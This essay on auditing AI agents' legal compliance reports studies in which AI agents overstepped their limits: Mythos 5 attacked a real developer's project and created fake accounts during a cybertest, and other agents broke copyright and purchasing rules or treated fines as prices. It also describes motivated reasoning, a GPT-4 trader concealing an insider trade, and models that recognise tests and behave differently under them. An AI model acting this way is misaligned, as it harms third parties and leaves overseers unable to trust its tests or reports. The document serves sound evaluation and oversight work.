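An auditor who swaps definitions in the ordinance is still testing only the agent's answers. The agent could answer every version correctly and still send the robot across the park. Nobody asks it about the ordinance while it is working, so it may plan the route without considering the law. It may also notice the ordinance and go ahead anyway, or read "vehicle" broadly when the auditor asks and narrowly when an order is late.

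Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that an agent's conduct either complies with the law or violates it, whatever the agent's legal status. To find out which, the auditor has to watch the agent carry out tasks.

### Legal compliance during ordinary work

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave 11 models commercial jobs such as choosing the main picture for a company's website. The files were 100 public-domain photographs and 100 copyrighted ones, in pairs that looked alike. The agent could open each file's copyright notice with a tool, and a lawful choice was always available.

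The researchers worded each request in four ways, and 176 people without legal training did the same jobs. The table shows how often the people and three of the models chose a copyrighted picture, averaged over three kinds of job.

| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told to hurry and not worry about licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
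| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

An agent that ignored copyright would choose a copyrighted picture about half the time, as Llama-4-Scout did when nobody mentioned copyright. A reminder helped every model, so the models could apply the rule but often did not do so without one. Claude and GPT-5.2 did better when the user told them not to worry about licenses than when the user didn't mention licenses. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright may prompt these models to comply.

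The researchers also read the records of 100 violations. In about 45 percent, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25 percent, it opened the notice but later lost track of it, or reasoned that the user must have a license because the picture was in the project folder. In about 10 percent, it put the user's instructions ahead of the law. The rest were miscellaneous errors. The argument about the project folder has some basis, since companies do buy stock photographs, but the benchmark still counts using the picture as a violation because nothing showed that the user had a license.

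In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) put the rule directly in the agent's instructions. Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant and chose among five suppliers. Three charged $2,800 to $3,100 but had no environmental certificate, while the two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800.

When the instructions said that a state regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. When the researchers added that the fine was $2,400 and that the company was unlikely to be caught, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4, though five models stayed at 100 percent. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs. The requirement was the same in both versions, so these two models were treating the fine as a price, as would the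 "AI henchman" that O'Keefe and colleagues warn about.

Average compliance across all the wordings and fines ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent, depending on the model. These averages are hard to interpret as obedience to law, because in a third of the conditions the instructions said that using certified suppliers was "not mandatory", so an agent that chose a cheaper, uncertified one broke no rule. Another third used a neutral statement that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, which is less clear than "requires".

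Deadlines had the largest effect. With the neutral wording and a small fine, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9 percent of the time when the user said the order was urgent. The certified suppliers also took about five days longer to deliver. An instruction to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked, restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5, and three models stayed at zero.

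Most of these violations were easy to spot because the agents mentioned the regulation in 96 percent of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 were among the most compliant models but had the highest rates of violations with no mention of the regulation, at 7.4 and 6.6 percent.

The purchasing agents probably mentioned the rule so often because it was in their instructions. A delivery agent may have to look up the park ordinance, as the agents in the copyright study had to open the notice. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which gives agents harmless-looking requests in six areas of EU law, reports that including the text of the relevant regulation improved compliance but did not guarantee it, and that larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones.

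### Claude Mythos 5 and the software developer

The clearest recent case of an agent acting against its own stated judgment comes from a July 2026 security test, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. AISI runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*.

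During a UK AISI cybertesting exercise, Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

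In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They started from the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the code, and corrected wording that described the developer as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements or clues that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. From each version of the summary, they had the model continue the task in some runs and answer questions about the developer in others.

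After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it went on attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions in place. Most runs stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and 3 of 25 still continued.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap.

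Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Mythos 5 also argued badly when the researchers asked whether the developer was real. In 90 percent of its answers, it treated a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the task continue, and called this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to check.

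Anthropic had reported similar behavior in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), which covers four other cases of its models breaking into real systems during tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. For the Mythos 5 incident, the researchers showed each piece of output the model had received to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized only about 1 percent as real.

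Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. At one point in a replay, the stronger evidence raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went beyond the test environment stayed near 45 percent. Bluntly stating that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run, although in 22 percent of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

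Both investigations concern harm and authorization more than the meaning of a statute. Mythos 5 made a factual error about whether its targets were real. But applying a law also requires getting the facts right, and an agent that misjudges them can wrongly conclude that a rule doesn't apply. A delivery agent that reads "vehicle" correctly might still wrongly conclude that the path lies just outside the park, so an auditor should check the facts in the log against a map. Anthropic also mentions a case closer to law, in which Claude Fable 5 justified joining a price-fixing scheme during a business test after calling the practice unethical.

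### Comparing the agent's answers with its actions

An auditor can test an agent's legal readings much as AISI tested judgments about harm. In one session, the agent is given the ordinance and the facts of a trip and asked whether the trip is lawful. In another, it is given an ordinary delivery job with the same facts and access to the same ordinance, and the auditor records what it does. The sessions have to be separate because asking about the law reminds the agent of it, and a reminder cut Claude 4.5 Opus's copyright violations from 38 to 11 percent.

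Suppose the auditor does this for 100 tasks, with these invented results:

| Agent's reading when asked | Tasks | Refrained | Went ahead | Share refrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law prohibits it | 80 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| The law permits it | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |

When the agent read the law as prohibiting an action, it refrained in 75 percent of tasks. In the other 20 tasks, it did something it had called unlawful. When it saw no legal obstacle, it still refrained in 25 percent of tasks, perhaps because the road happened to be quicker. If the agent had refrained equally often in both rows, its reading would have made no visible difference. The gap of 50 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 21 points either way, is therefore evidence that its readings and actions are connected.

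Counting matches alone would be misleading. The agent's action matched its reading in 75 of the 100 tasks, but an agent that always refrained, regardless of its reading, would match in 80.

The 20 apparent violations may also come from changes in the agent's reading rather than disobedience. Suppose the agent always acts on its reading, but its reading changes between sessions in a quarter of the tasks. It would then go ahead in 20 of the 80 tasks and refrain in 5 of the 20, which matches the table. To rule this out, the auditor should ask for each reading twice, in separate sessions. If only 3 percent of the readings change, those changes would explain only two or three of the 20 violations.

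The gap also doesn't prove that the reading caused the action. The trips the agent considers unlawful might be the ones where the park is crowded and slow. An authority swap within the delivery task would help, because the crowds would stay the same.

The auditor also needs a record of the agent's steps to find out what went wrong. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) proposes a benchmark that examines the full record of a task in which success conflicts with the rules, because checking only the result can hide violations along the way. Suppose the records of the 20 violations show this:

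- In 9, the agent never looked at the ordinance. The developer could make it look up park rules before planning any route.
- In 4, it noted the ban and went ahead. A program that blocks the route based on the log would prevent this.
- In 7, it adopted a narrower meaning of "vehicle" than it had given when asked. The developer could require it to keep its earlier reading unless the law or the facts have changed.

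The auditor should also check the tasks in which the agent refrained. In a separate evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outside party in 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. When Opus 5 held back, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Similarly, if a robot stays out of the park because the gate is locked, the auditor learns nothing about how the agent treats the ordinance. The test should include trips on which breaking the rule would be easy and save time.

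The agent's answer may also depend on when the auditor asks. Anthropic paused the record of the Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this peaked at about 88 percent soon after the model chose its plan and later fell almost to zero. An auditor can copy a long session at several points and question the copies while the original continues.

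Reminders wore off similarly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns after the reminder. An ordinance the agent reads at the start of a long shift may therefore have little influence by the time the robot reaches the gate.

### Predicting what the agent will do

The auditor could also take one general reading from the agent's log and check whether it predicts what the agent does in new cases. Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a similar test for models' explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers compared such expectations with the models' answers and found that they were often wrong, including those based on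 GPT-4's explanations, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions.

For the delivery agent, the auditor could give an outsider the logged reading that a vehicle is "any means of carrying people or goods", along with descriptions of 40 new trips. The outsider predicts whether the agent will use the park on each trip. A second outsider makes the same predictions without seeing the reading. If the first is right 85 percent of the time and the second 70 percent, the reading has removed half of the errors:

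(0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5.

The second outsider is necessary because people can predict much of what an agent will do from common sense alone, such as keeping a truck off the lawn. The most useful trips are those on which plausible readings lead to different decisions. For example, if a worker is pushing a handcart of groceries, the logged reading would keep the handcart out, but a reading limited to things people ride in or drive would let it in.

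Wrong predictions can show what the reading leaves out. If the first outsider predicts well for punctual orders and badly for late ones, the deadline is probably affecting the route.

A language model could make the predictions cheaply, as an AI agent did in the later study by Karvonen and colleagues. A model closely related to the delivery agent might predict correctly because it tends to behave the same way, so the auditor should have the same model make predictions with and without the reading.

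A reading can predict what the agent does even if the agent never consulted it, because the reading may just describe the agent's habits accurately. Such a description may be enough for a city that wants to know where the robots will go, but not if the city later amends the ordinance, since the agent's habits may stay the same.

### Performative compliance

All these tests assume that the agent behaves the same way when it is not being tested. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) argues that it may not. The paper's main objection is technical, and it accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, citing Spanish and British investment funds as precedents.

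O'Keefe and colleagues want some agents, especially those that exercise government power, to demonstrate that they follow the law before anyone deploys them. But a capable agent may recognize the demonstration as a test. If it must pass to be deployed, it has a motive to obey the law during the test whatever it would do afterwards, and that motive may not appear in its written reasoning. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance" and warns that the framework could reward "the simulation, rather than the substance, of lawful behaviour".

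Kolt and colleagues cite good evidence that models recognize tests, including several studies in which models did so or concealed their misalignment. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 but suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2 percent of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45 percent of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the newer models' improvement is real.

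An agent that suspects its surroundings are fake may also behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver an attack in 32 percent. It might have been more careful if it had believed the target was real. A test can therefore make an agent look more or less lawful than it would be in real use.

The objection casts more doubt on a pass than on a failure. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Models sometimes say this during real work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that put the rate at 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic.

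Most of the agents that failed in these studies do not seem to have been performing for the test, since an agent doing that would have obeyed the rule. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, and the purchasing agents usually mentioned the rule they broke. But some of the agents that passed may have obeyed the rule only because they were being tested. Agents have also hidden illegal conduct. Okamoto and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure to deliver results, made an illegal insider trade and concealed its reasoning from its manager.

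Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark to detect agents whose compliance depends on the context. The proposal also includes training that makes lawful conduct part of a model's self-concept, and monitoring after deployment, with the power to restrict what an agent can do. A model might recognize this benchmark, like any other, as a test. Monitoring is more promising because it covers real deliveries. Suppose the agent enters the park against its own reading of the rule on 1 percent of 1,000 test trips and 4 percent of 1,000 real ones. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. If the real trips were no more urgent and entering the park saved no more time on them, the auditor should suspect that the agent behaves better in tests.

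The monitor should rely more on the agent's actions than on its reasoning. Anthropic found that the monitors it uses to review models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A program that compares the robot's location with the park boundary avoids this problem, but can catch only violations that someone defined in advance.

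An agent that knows it is being monitored may behave well for that reason. The overseer can rely on that behavior while the monitoring continues, but can't treat it as evidence of what the agent would do unmonitored.
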